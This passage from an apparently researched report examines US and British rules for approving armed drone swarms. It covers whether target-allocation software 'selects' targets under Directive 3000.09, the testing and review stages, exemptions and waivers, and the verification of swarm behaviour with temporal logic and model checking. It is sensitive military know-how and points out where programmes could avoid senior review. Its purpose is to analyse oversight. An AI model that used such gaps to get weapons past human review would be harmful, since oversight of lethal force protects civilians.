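In one simple design, only the operator can add targets, and the drones send newly seen objects to the operator as suggestions. This keeps the swarm semi-autonomous, but it needs a working radio link, and a swarm that has just lost two drones to the enemy may not have one. Without the link, the drones would have to ignore the sixth vehicle or wait.

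### Is allocation only bookkeeping?

A developer who wants the semi-autonomous label could argue like this:

1. To select a target is to identify it for engagement.
2. The operator has done this for every target on the list.
3. The software can match drones to targets on the list, but it cannot add any.
4. Whatever division it settles on, the swarm therefore attacks only targets that an operator selected.
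5. The directive expressly allows semi-autonomous weapons to prioritise selected targets and to time their fire.

It follows that allocation is bookkeeping. A taxi dispatcher decides which car goes to which address, and in what order, without choosing the customers.

This reading of the directive is hard to fault if the software cannot add targets. But it might add one by mistake, as in the example of the tractor behind the barn, or because it was designed to, as with the sixth vehicle.

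A critic can accept all five steps and still object to the word "bookkeeping", because the list alone often does not determine who is attacked. If an operator marks all twelve objects the cameras have found, and the swarm has only five drones left, the software picks one of 792 possible sets of five targets. It does so using target values and hit probabilities that may come from the developers or from a trained network. The operator has approved an attack on each object, but never chose these five over the other seven. A hurried operator may well mark everything in sight, because that takes less thought than choosing.

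Timing matters for a similar reason. A truck that stood alone when the operator marked it may be next to a bus ten minutes later. Reassignment can also do harm if the software wrongly records a burning tank as intact and sends another drone while the crew are climbing out or medics are treating them. The operator selected the truck and the tank, but who is near them when the drones arrive depends on the software's choices.

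Gubrud (2015) objected that the 2012 version of the directive exempted semi-autonomous weapons from the certification requirement. In his view, this cleared them, including those intended to kill people, for immediate development and use. The 2023 version still exempts them from senior review.

The developer has the better case on the wording. Under the directive, a system's class depends on whether an operator selected the targets, not on the order in which the software reaches them. But the critic is right about the consequences, and the class is a poor guide to how much harm an allocation error can do. The two sides disagree least when the target list is short and recent and there are enough drones for every target on it, because the software then has little left to choose.

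### Pressure to redraw the line

Tan's article responds to a June 2026 White House memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. He argues that the definitions need tightening, not a wholesale rewrite, and first asks the Pentagon to clarify how narrowly a specific target group must be defined. Because the directive's examples all contain the word "particular", he infers that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but he thinks the Pentagon should address borderline cases directly.

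His second request concerns AI outside the weapon, such as software that plans attacks and proposes them to commanders. He expects individual weapons to become parts of larger networks, which would make definitions that focus on the weapon system harder to apply. This already matters for centralized swarms. If a computer on the ground draws up the target list and the drones only carry it out, someone who inspects the drones alone will find only allocation.

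Just Security published no replacement wording with these requests. To settle the case of the scattered tanks, a definition would probably have to state how old the operator's information may be and whether vehicles that join or leave a group still count as part of it. The 90 days ended in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December.

The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack, in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June. The document describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".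 The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

The doctrine does not change how the directive classifies weapons. A swarm that starts attacks by itself while a person watches is still an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it needs senior review unless an exemption applies. Under the doctrine, "commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area of operations, whatever automated tools they use. This bears on the bookkeeping argument because a semi-autonomous weapon may handle priorities and timing by itself. A commander can therefore be responsible for choices made by software that never went through senior review.

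When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This reply is about present practice, so it does not contradict the new chapter, which describes a possible future. The official did not explain which decisions are critical or what counts as selecting. Under the developer's interpretation, a swarm could pick five of the twelve objects an operator had marked without contradicting the official's statement about selection.

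## Who must approve the software and on what conditions

Nobody outside the Pentagon can be sure which rules now apply to an official deciding whether to approve a drone swarm. The latest public text of Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023, and the update due in September 2026 does not appear to have been made public by early December.

President Trump ordered the update on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set a deadline of 3 September and called for a yearly review of the text. The update may be late, or the department may have approved it without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules could stay secret.

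The memorandum does not specify how the reviews should change. The update has to fit a general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but that policy also calls for rigorous testing, verification and validation. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients published a week after the signing, warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a wider definition that would count the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would matter for allocation software on a headquarters computer, because the 2023 directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and a developer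 could argue that such software falls outside it.

The White House memorandum also gave officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI, which go to the White House before any publication. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer would therefore need approval before sending a new allocation rule to a fielded swarm. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Read strictly, this would require testers to fly a swarm meant for open plains over forests and towns as well.

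Until a new text appears, the 2023 directive is the best public guide to what an approving official has to ask for.

### Tests for every armed swarm

Section 3 of the Department of Defense directive sets out the testing for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. The testing is meant to ensure that a system works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and that it is robust enough to minimize failures.

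Hardware and software go through verification and validation, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. The testing has to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". A distributed swarm can go wrong in this way. In the earlier example of the lost message, all three drones went to target A although each had followed its rule correctly. Testing one drone would never show this, so testers have to run the whole group, vary what each drone knows, and look for results that none of the individual rules would lead them to expect. The directive does not specify how much of this testing is enough.

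Testers have to repeat cyber testing as the system develops. For an auction-based swarm, this would presumably include trying to feed the drones false bids. If the system uses AI, testers also have to confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the result is only as good as those requirements. For example, if they don't specify how the classifier should handle a burning vehicle, the AI can pass without being tested on one.

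Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new data. Suppose the enemy fits tanks with a new kind of cage and the classifier starts to label them as trucks. If the software took six months to correct, the swarm would be a poor weapon and possibly a dangerous one. But the faster engineers can change the software, the more often they create a version that nobody has tested in the field.

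### The development review and the fielding review

An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval from three officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve it both times. The third approval comes from the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

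Officials examine mostly designs and plans in the development review and mostly evidence in the fielding review. The Department of Defense lists what they must verify in each.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the interface, tactics and training allow it |
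| Limits of time and area | The design keeps attacks within them, or else stops or asks the operator | Not listed again |
| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of it | Not listed again |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
| Correcting faults | Not listed | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough |
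| Monitoring in use | Not listed | A scheme is in place to notice changes in the environment, the data and the use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The limits on time and area still apply after the development review, because the directive's general policy repeats them and requires testing to provide confidence that the system will stay within them. The risk to bystanders, however, is addressed before fielding only indirectly, through the legal review and the requirement to test in proportion to the consequences of an unintended engagement.

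Before fielding, the officials verify that the tests assess the swarm's performance, reliability and effectiveness, but the directive sets no score that the swarm must reach. They could therefore approve a swarm with mediocre test results if they thought it good enough for its purpose, or reject one with good results.

The two-step process is also designed around weapons that the Pentagon develops. In a major programme, formal development begins at a set point; in other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review. A company that writes allocation software with private money may have passed the equivalent point years before offering it for sale. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon will develop and then field, which suggests that a finished product might go through only the fielding review. Senior officials would then not examine the target selection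 logic until it had become expensive to change.

Fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so the strikes on inflatable tanks at Camp Blanding needed no fielding approval under any classification. Fielding does include putting prototypes into operational use, so calling a swarm a prototype would not exempt it from review if a unit took it to war.

### What a tester can measure

Some of these requirements are easy to measure. The directive requires a system to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to stop or ask the operator. If the order for the eight-drone mission covers 20 minutes and an area of four kilometres by four, testers can check the flight records for strikes outside that area or after that time. They can also time how long engineers take to correct the label on the caged tanks and reload the software.

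Other requirements describe something measurable but set no pass mark. Interfaces, for example, must be "readily understandable to trained operators". An experiment can show how many soldiers misread a screen, but one official may accept an error rate of two per cent and another may not. The requirement to minimise failures also lacks a pass mark. The Department of Defense explains that it means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. This clarification is sensible, since a swarm that never attacked would be useless, but it includes no figure. The department leaves the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to work overseen by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

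The directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is even harder to test, because it isn't clear what to measure. Suppose a swarm proposes twelve targets and the operator has 40 seconds to approve or reject them, a little over three seconds for each. Testers could include a civilian bus among the twelve and run the trial with 20 operators. If six of them approve the attack on the bus, there may be a problem with the screen, the training or the time limit, but the testers still can't tell from the directive whether the swarm fails. An official might require more time per target, or decide that the commander had already exercised enough judgment by choosing the area.

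The phrase does not mean that a person must approve each target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the Pentagon's policy did not require a "human in the loop". The 2023 text does not contain those words either.

There is a case for leaving the phrase open. A ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond, while a commander planning an attack on a column has much longer, so a rule that set a fixed number of seconds or clicks would suit one of them badly. But if the phrase is left open, two groups of officials could look at the same six mistakes out of 20 and reach opposite decisions, and no further test would show which group was right.

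### When a change reopens the approval

After initial operational testing, any change to the system needs verification, validation and testing to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, directs this process. Engineers should use simulation and other automated tools whenever they can.

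The directive describes the task in terms of operating states. A drone in the swarm might be searching, waiting for an assignment, attacking or returning, and a table called a state transition matrix shows which state can follow which. An update might let a drone that is already attacking go back to waiting because another drone has just destroyed its target. That adds a new transition between existing states, and under the directive such a change may require operational testing of the whole system again.

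This works well for software that engineers wrote as a list of states and rules, but less well for a learned policy. The Department of Defense defines an operating state as a variable or vector (a list of numbers) that reflects the system's status. A neural network that takes in dozens of positions, battery levels and radio links has a practically unlimited number of such states. Retraining can change the network's response to any of them without adding a new state.

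Preserving safety features is also a modest standard, because an update could leave the boundary check and the stop command intact and still send four drones to one tank. Testing only the safety features would not reveal that error.

A modified autonomous weapon needs both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from those approved earlier that the approval no longer covers it. How much can change before then depends on how broadly the officials wrote the approval. Replacing an auction with a learned policy would seem to be a substantial change of algorithm. But on the test range described earlier, raising target B's value from 6 to 12 would move one drone from A to B without changing the algorithm. A programme office could treat this as routine mission planning, although it changes which target the swarm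 attacks more heavily.

The rule on new reviews applies only to modified weapons, so if the enemy learns to defeat a swarm whose software hasn't changed, no new senior review follows automatically. The military branch that owns the swarm must monitor for changes that call for more testing, and detecting the problem would depend largely on how well it does this.

### Ways around the senior review

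The widest exemption from approval covers semi-autonomous weapons. Operator-supervised defensive weapons are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers. Exemption depends on intended use, so the same drones may need approval for some missions but not others. Eight interceptors that protect a reconnaissance drone from incoming drones, with an operator watching, could be exempt. If a commander then wanted to send them to attack a column of tanks, they would need approval first.

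The directive says the Pentagon's purchasing rules must require a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt from review, once before development and again before fielding. A working group with members from the policy, legal and testing offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the service or agency asks it to. The directive does not require the group to check exemptions otherwise, so a service or agency that wants its swarm quickly has a reason not to ask.

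The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who sign them. The directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for waivers. Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers. This lets legislators ask questions, but it does not replace the waived review, and they may not know how the swarm performed in its tests.

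Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. A critic concerned mainly with testing could object more narrowly that the review most likely to stop a bad swarm is the easiest for a programme to avoid.

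Defenders of the directive can correctly reply that its text still requires scrutiny of weapons that get no senior review. The waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the testing in section 3 and the legal review still apply, as they do to semi-autonomous weapons.

Outside checks on that testing are uneven, however. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must oversee and evaluate the developmental testing of all these weapons. But the independent test office approves operational test plans only for major programmes and others under its oversight. A swarm of $35,000 drones may fall into neither group. In that case, the service that wants the swarm could plan the operational tests, run them and judge the results without that office's approval. The reply is therefore more convincing for an expensive missile than for cheap drones.

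The Pentagon does not seem to have publicly named a weapon that passed the review. CSIS described the process as "incredibly rigorous", which could have discouraged applications. Programmes may also have designed their weapons to fit an exemption, or gone through the review in secret. Without a published case, developers have no example showing what level of human judgement officials accept as appropriate or how much testing satisfies them.

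### What Congress might write into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027 in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process for autonomous weapons into law and add criteria for testing. The Pentagon could then no longer abolish the reviews by reissuing its own directive. But the draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

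The draft keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgement but adds required features. Operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene and end an attack. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give operators enough data to monitor what is happening, and record the data and logic behind its target selection.

Testers could check most of this. They could measure how long a stop order takes to reach the eight drones and how many never receive it because they are behind a ridge. Manual control is harder to imagine, because one operator cannot fly eight drones at once. The fail-safe might have to send most of them to a holding area while the operator controlled one.

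One-way attack drones make the records hard to keep because they destroy their own memory when they hit. For anyone to explain afterwards why drone 3 went to target B, the swarm would have to transmit the data behind each drone's choice of target before impact, over the same radio links that the auction needs. A centralised swarm could keep the records on its main computer.

The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses could be the most useful entries. If a swarm assigns a drone to an ambulance and the operator cancels the attack in time, the test may count as a success because nobody is hurt, but the next approving official should still be told what happened. The independent test office would be responsible for ensuring that the systems work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request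 in the same year cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The draft had not become law by mid-November. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the committee, expected the authorisation act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described an uncertain future for both, with little time left before Democrats take control of both chambers. If the present Congress does not pass the act before its term ends in early January, the next one will have to reintroduce it.

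Another provision could change who does the testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal for a command for robotic and autonomous systems with authority over operational tests. The Pentagon has its own plan to set up such a command by October 2027. Until then, a joint task force is to handle operational testing, training and deployment. An organisation that has promised to deploy a swarm by a certain date is a poor judge of whether it needs more testing, although the soldiers who will use the swarm are well placed to notice problems such as a confusing screen.

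### The legal weapons review

Military lawyers must determine whether the forces could use the weapon lawfully at all. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires this review of states that have joined the treaty. Whenever they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. The Department of Defense directive extends them to semi-autonomous weapons and to modifications of existing ones.

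The lawyers ask, among other things, whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a specific military target. The answers for a rifle hold as long as its design stays the same, but the last answer for a swarm depends on test results, because lawyers can't tell from the code how often the software will confuse a tank with a tractor. A legal review that relies on thin testing will therefore miss what the tests missed.

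The law also forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders normally judge this for each attack, but allocation software can change the balance afterwards. On the test range, a third drone sent to A removes only 1.25 points of expected target value, but its warhead is as dangerous to anyone nearby as the first. The textbook formula leaves out bystanders, so unless the designers add a term or a limit for them, the software will count the small gain from the third strike and ignore the added danger to civilians.

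A state checks a weapon when it adopts it, so later software updates may escape review. The American rule on modifications helps, provided somebody recognises an update as a modification. But the "in-field learning" that the Pentagon wants from Swarm Forge would let a swarm adjust its target types during a mission, hours after the last legal review. Lawyers could perhaps review the limits within which the swarm may learn, and refuse approval if there were none. They may have little time to do so, because a Pentagon memorandum covered in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* already sets a ten-day target for reviewing weapons against drones.

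Article 36 does not prescribe a review method, require states to publish their reviews, or give an international body the power to check them. Two states could therefore review the same swarm and reach different conclusions without either knowing.

Britain has joined the protocol, and its military lawyers review new weapons. The government's 2022 policy on military AI requires human involvement, appropriate to the context, in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This requirement is about as hard to measure as the American one. Unlike the United States, Britain has declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, although a House of Lords committee urged it to in 2023. A British developer therefore gains less by arguing that its software only allocates targets, but there is also no published threshold above which a swarm automatically needs approval from the top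 of the ministry. The outcome for the swarm tested in Wales, which picked its own targets and waited for a person's go-ahead, would depend largely on how the reviewers regarded that go-ahead.

A UN treaty could eventually set a common standard. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, one of which repeats the duty to review new weapons. A group of government experts then worked on possible elements of an agreement and was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. By the end of 2025 it had not produced a text that all its members accepted. In December 2024, 166 states voted for further talks in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly can decide by majority, but its resolutions do not bind states.

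### Permission to fly

A swarm usually needs an airworthiness approval too, which covers whether the aircraft can take off, fly and land safely within stated limits. Each American service has its own authority for this, and Britain has the Military Aviation Authority. The requirements are generally lighter for small, cheap drones than for large ones, and a one-way attack drone may go through the safety process for munitions instead.

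Airworthiness engineers check what happens if a motor stops or a radio link fails, and whether the drones keep clear of each other and of other aircraft. They do not check whether the software chooses targets well, so a swarm could be approved as airworthy even if it would send every drone to the wrong tank.

Changes to the allocation software can still affect airworthiness. When a swarm reassigns a target, a drone has to turn, perhaps across the path of two others, and fly a route that nobody planned before take-off. It may also lack the battery power to return if the operator cancels the attack. If engineers approved the aircraft on the assumption that each drone would keep its original route, a new allocation rule can invalidate their work even though the wings, motors and autopilot have not changed. Whoever approves the update therefore has to tell the airworthiness engineers about it,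 even if it looks like a change to tactics.

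## Stating and proving correct behaviour

The approval rules require evidence that a swarm works as intended, but testers can check this only if somebody has written down the intended behaviour precisely. "The swarm must obey its operator" is too vague because it doesn't specify how quickly a drone must obey, how long an order lasts, or what a drone should do when it cannot receive the operator's signals.

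### Four demands as testable properties

Suppose an official makes four demands of the eight-drone swarm. Engineers could turn them into the following properties, with figures invented for illustration.

| Demand | Testable property |
|---|---|
| Attack only what the operator chose | At every moment, each drone's target is on the operator's list, or the drone has no target |
| Do not act on old orders | No drone keeps an assignment for more than ten minutes unless the operator renews it |
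| Stop when told | Within five seconds of a recall, every drone has received it or has stopped by itself |
| Do not double up by mistake | No two drones hold conflicting assignments for more than three seconds |

Each property concerns a few variables and how they change over time, so a computer can go through a flight record and find every violation. Engineers often write such properties in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always", "eventually" and "within three seconds" to ordinary logic. The last property becomes:

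always (conflict → within 3 s, no conflict)

Some planning software starts from formulas of this kind. *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (2026) mentions earlier work on calculating routes and task allocations that satisfy a temporal-logic specification.

Writing the properties down exposes gaps in the demands. If the operator deletes a target and a drone learns of it two seconds later, the drone has violated the first property for two seconds. The engineers could require only that the target be on the last list the drone received. But a drone that has been out of contact for an hour could then attack a target on an hour-old list, which is one reason to have the ten-minute limit. That limit works only if the drones cannot renew their own assignments.

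The recall is harder, because no software can guarantee that a radio message arrives. The second half of the property covers the case where it doesn't. Suppose the ground station sends an ordinary signal every second until it issues a recall, and a drone stops if it receives none for five seconds. A drone that misses the recall received its last ordinary signal before the recall was sent, so it stops within five seconds of the recall.

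This small proof assumes that the drone's clock is accurate, that signals arrive almost instantly, and that no drone stores an old signal and passes it on later. A swarm whose drones relay messages for each other could easily violate the last assumption. The rule also has the drawback that any drone that spends more than five seconds behind a ridge abandons its attack. The specification also has to define "stopped", because a quadcopter can hover but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying or come down.

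For the fourth property, engineers have to define a conflict. The best plan on the test range sent two drones to target A, so a conflict must mean more drones at a target than the plan calls for. Two drones that cannot exchange messages cannot discover a conflict between them, so the specification has to exempt them or require a drone to drop its target when it loses contact. Protocols that secure stronger agreement need more messages, and *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026) considers this extra traffic often too much for low-power drone networks. The guarantees for auctions also assume that information spreads in time, and *CC-OPI* (2026) reports that auctions produce substantially worse solutions when it does not.

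All four properties are safety properties, meaning that something bad never happens. A swarm that never takes off satisfies all of them, so the specification also needs liveness properties, meaning that something good eventually happens, such as every listed target getting a drone while any are available.

A statement of correct behaviour should also cover partial failure. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out requirements for a swarm of robots that fetch and store coats in a public cloakroom. One requires that less than 10 per cent of the robots be stationary outside the delivery area, where stationary means not having moved for more than ten seconds. Another limits the increase in stationary robots when a tenth of the swarm loses all communication. An attack swarm of eight drones could have a similar requirement, limiting how many targets may go without a drone when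 two of the drones lose communication.

### Judgements that resist this treatment

Some requirements in the law of war seem to fit in the table. One is proportionality, which requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Another requires those who plan an attack to take feasible precautions, which means doing what is practically possible to check the target and spare civilians.

Proportionality is hard to write as an inequality, with expected harm below some multiple of expected advantage, because harm and advantage have no common unit and nobody has agreed on the multiple. The advantage of destroying a tank also depends on facts the swarm has no data on, such as whether its column is about to reach an undefended bridge or has already been ordered to surrender. Two experienced commanders given the same information could reasonably disagree.

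Another difficulty is that feasibility depends on what else the attacker could have done. Perhaps the commander could have waited ten minutes for a bus to pass, sent a drone for a closer look, or used a smaller warhead. A flight record shows what the swarm did, and perhaps the options its software compared, but the software can compare only the options its designers included.

Engineers can still write testable limits that serve these judgements, such as "no strike within 100 metres of a marked school", and these are probably worth having. However, a strike 110 metres away could still be disproportionate, so keeping to the limit would not guarantee that a swarm complied with the law. The cloakroom requirements in *AERoS* also express safety as numbers, for example by limiting robots to 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a visitor. Testing can show that the robots keep to that speed,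 but a person had to decide that it was slow enough.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a testing guide written for the Pentagon, advises "extreme caution" when testers treat a subjective standard, such as acceptable collateral damage, as the correct answer. If the testers themselves decide how much collateral damage is acceptable, the software's score will partly measure its agreement with them.

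### When nobody knows the right allocation

A tester can detect a violation of any of the four properties without knowing which drone should have gone to which target. Judging whether the swarm divided its targets well is much harder. In software testing, an oracle is a means of telling right results from wrong ones. Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, describe the lack of an oracle as a critical problem for autonomous systems.

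For small allocation problems, testers can use the exhaustive search described earlier as an oracle. For large ones, results are an unreliable measure of the software's decisions because they depend partly on luck. Even under the best division on the test range, A survives 25 per cent of the time, and a bad division can still succeed.

Porter and colleagues compare this to American football, where it is easier to judge each play by the yards gained than by whether the team won. They recommend measuring intermediate progress and having experts examine the reasons for a decision. In an auction, experts could read the bids and see that drone 3 went to A because a message was missing, but with a learned policy there may be no such reasons to read.

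Metamorphic testing compares related runs, so testers do not need to know the correct answer. On the test range, renumbering the three identical drones should not change how much value survives. Doubling the value of both targets should not change how the drones are divided between them, unless the formula includes a fixed penalty for each weapon used. Adding a fourth drone should not increase the value that survives. If any of these relations fails, the testers have something to investigate.

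But software that sent every drone to B would pass all three tests. Relations can reveal some faults, but they cannot show that an allocation is good. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) notes that finding effective relations often takes expertise and a lot of manual work. An approximate algorithm may also violate a sensible relation without containing a programming error, for example if renumbering the drones changes how it breaks ties.

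Adigun and colleagues tried the method on simulated drones. In one test, two drones flew separate paths and then flew them in the opposite direction. The distances had to match within one metre and the times within three seconds. In one run the times differed by about seven seconds, because a drone was slow to register that it had reached a waypoint. The researchers attributed this to an overloaded computer, widened the tolerance to ten seconds and had no more failures. That may have been reasonable for their purposes, but a seven-second delay would be a serious problem for a swarm that has to resolve conflicts within three seconds.

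Metamorphic testing has since been applied to robots with learned controllers. Valle (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, tested five models on four tasks with two simulated robots and found various failures besides uncompleted tasks. Existing checks of whether a robot had finished its task could miss how badly it had performed. An allocation test that only counts destroyed tanks could likewise miss how badly the software had allocated targets.

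### Why checking each drone does not check the swarm

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from the members' interactions with each other and their surroundings, and that nobody programmed into any single member. It can be useful, as when drones spread out to cover an area, or harmful. Not every surprise is emergent. Porter and colleagues describe a self-driving car that takes a shortcut through a cornfield because its designers never taught it which surfaces are for driving, a fault that testing the car by itself would reveal.

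*An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (Mirzaei and Esposito, 2014) reports a fault in auctions of the kind described earlier that testing a single drone would not reveal. Suppose two drones carry two missiles each and bid on a radar and a launcher. The two targets are worth more together, so each drone raises its bid for the second target on its list.

1. Drone 1 starts with the radar. It bids 10 for the radar and 30 for the launcher.
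2. Drone 2 starts with the launcher. It bids 10 for the launcher and 20 for the radar.
3. The drones exchange bids. Drone 1 has lost the radar, and drone 2 has lost the launcher.
4. A drone that loses a target must also drop any target it added later. Drone 1 therefore gives up the launcher, and drone 2 gives up the radar.
5. Both targets are free again, so the drones make the same bids as before.

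This cycle never ends, although both drones follow the rules. Either drone would take both targets if it were alone. One-way attack drones cannot enter this cycle, because each holds only one target. The cycle also cannot occur if a drone's bids never rise as its list of targets grows. The auction proofs require this condition, known as diminishing returns.

A single broken robot can also disrupt an otherwise working swarm. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a robot that held its whole swarm in place because its wheels would not turn while the rest of it worked normally. A robot that had failed completely might have done less harm, since the others could have left it behind.

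According to Porter and colleagues, testing the drones in pairs is not enough either, because one interaction can set off others and some effects occur only among three or more systems. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) concludes that engineers have to verify both the individual robots and the team, possibly with different methods. The ISO robot safety standards that *AERoS* reviews cover individual robots and do not address properties of the swarm.

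### Model checking with two drones

Model checking examines every possible behaviour of a simplified description of a system. Engineers list the system's possible states, the steps that lead from one state to another, and the property they want to check. A program then explores every state the system can reach and either confirms that the property always holds or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that violates it. Researchers have used the method on drone missions since at least 2010, when *Modelling and Verification of Multiple UAV Mission Using SMV* checked a model of drones searching an area together.

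In this example, a swarm has two drones and one target that needs only one of them. Both drones see the target at the same moment and each claims it. One second later, drone 1 announces its claim, and drone 2 must give up its own claim if it receives the announcement. The property to check is the fourth in the table, that the conflict must last no more than three seconds.

The model has four states:

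- **Start:** neither drone has the target.
- **Conflict:** both have it, and drone 1 has yet to announce its claim.
- **Settled:** the claim has arrived, and only drone 1 has the target.
- **Stuck:** the claim has failed to arrive, and both drones still have the target.

The program begins at "start", which can only lead to "conflict". If the claim then arrives, the next state is "settled". If it doesn't, the next state is "stuck". Neither leads to a new state, so the program has explored every reachable state. In "stuck" the conflict lasts forever, so the program returns the path "start", "conflict", "stuck" as a counterexample.

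The engineers then change the rule so that drone 1 repeats its claim every second. The program finds another counterexample, in which every repetition fails to arrive. No change to the software can rule this out, so the engineers assume that the radio never fails to deliver more than two claims in a row. The model now has to count the failures, which gives it five states: start, conflict with no failures, conflict with one, conflict with two, and settled. After two failures the next claim must arrive, so the conflict lasts at most three seconds, and the program confirms the property for every possible run.

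The result depends on the assumption about the radio. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports an outdoor test in which eight small drones each received, on average, only about 60 per cent of the messages they should have. If every claim had a 40 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, three in a row would fail 6.4 per cent of the time, and about one conflict in 16 would last longer than the proven limit. Phillips and colleagues calculated that sending five messages gives a 99 per cent chance that at least one arrives. This calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but a drone behind a ridge may miss all five messages.

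With slightly larger swarms, a model checker can find failures that few people would anticipate. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) checks a rule for keeping robots within radio range of each other. A robot that loses contact with too many others turns around, and one that regains contact turns in a random direction. The property to be checked was that all the robots eventually connect. The model checker found a counterexample with three robots on a five-by-five grid, in which all three end up moving south for ever and one never rejoins the others. A simulation with random turns could run many times without producing this sequence.

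### From two drones to ten

The number of cases grows very quickly with the number of drones. Ten drones and five targets allow 5^10, or 9,765,625, assignments if every drone has a target. A computer can check these easily, but it can't check every pattern of message loss. Each of the ten drones can send to nine others, which makes 90 one-way links. A message on each link either arrives or does not, so a single round of messages has 2^90 possible patterns, or about 1.2 × 10^27. A computer that checked a billion patterns a second would need about 39 billion years. An eleventh drone would multiply the assignments by five and the patterns by about a million.

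Model checkers can represent many similar cases with a single formula instead of going through them one by one, but they can still handle only small systems. In Antuña and colleagues' work, three robots on a grid of eight cells by eight gave between 134 million and 2.8 billion states, depending on the order in which the robots could move. Mirzaei and Esposito needed about a day to check an auction with three bidders and two items. After they simplified the model, the check took less than two hours on a modest computer. Current computers are faster, but they can handle only a few more drones.

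The usual answer is abstraction, which means leaving details out of the model. Antuña and colleagues described every robot's position relative to one of them instead of by its place on the grid. Two situations that differ only because the whole group has moved or turned then count as one. For three robots on a six-by-six grid, this cut one check from almost ten hours to seven minutes. The method works if the robots are identical and their absolute position makes no difference. If the drones in a swarm carried different warheads and had a boundary they must not cross, the model would need some of the omitted details back.

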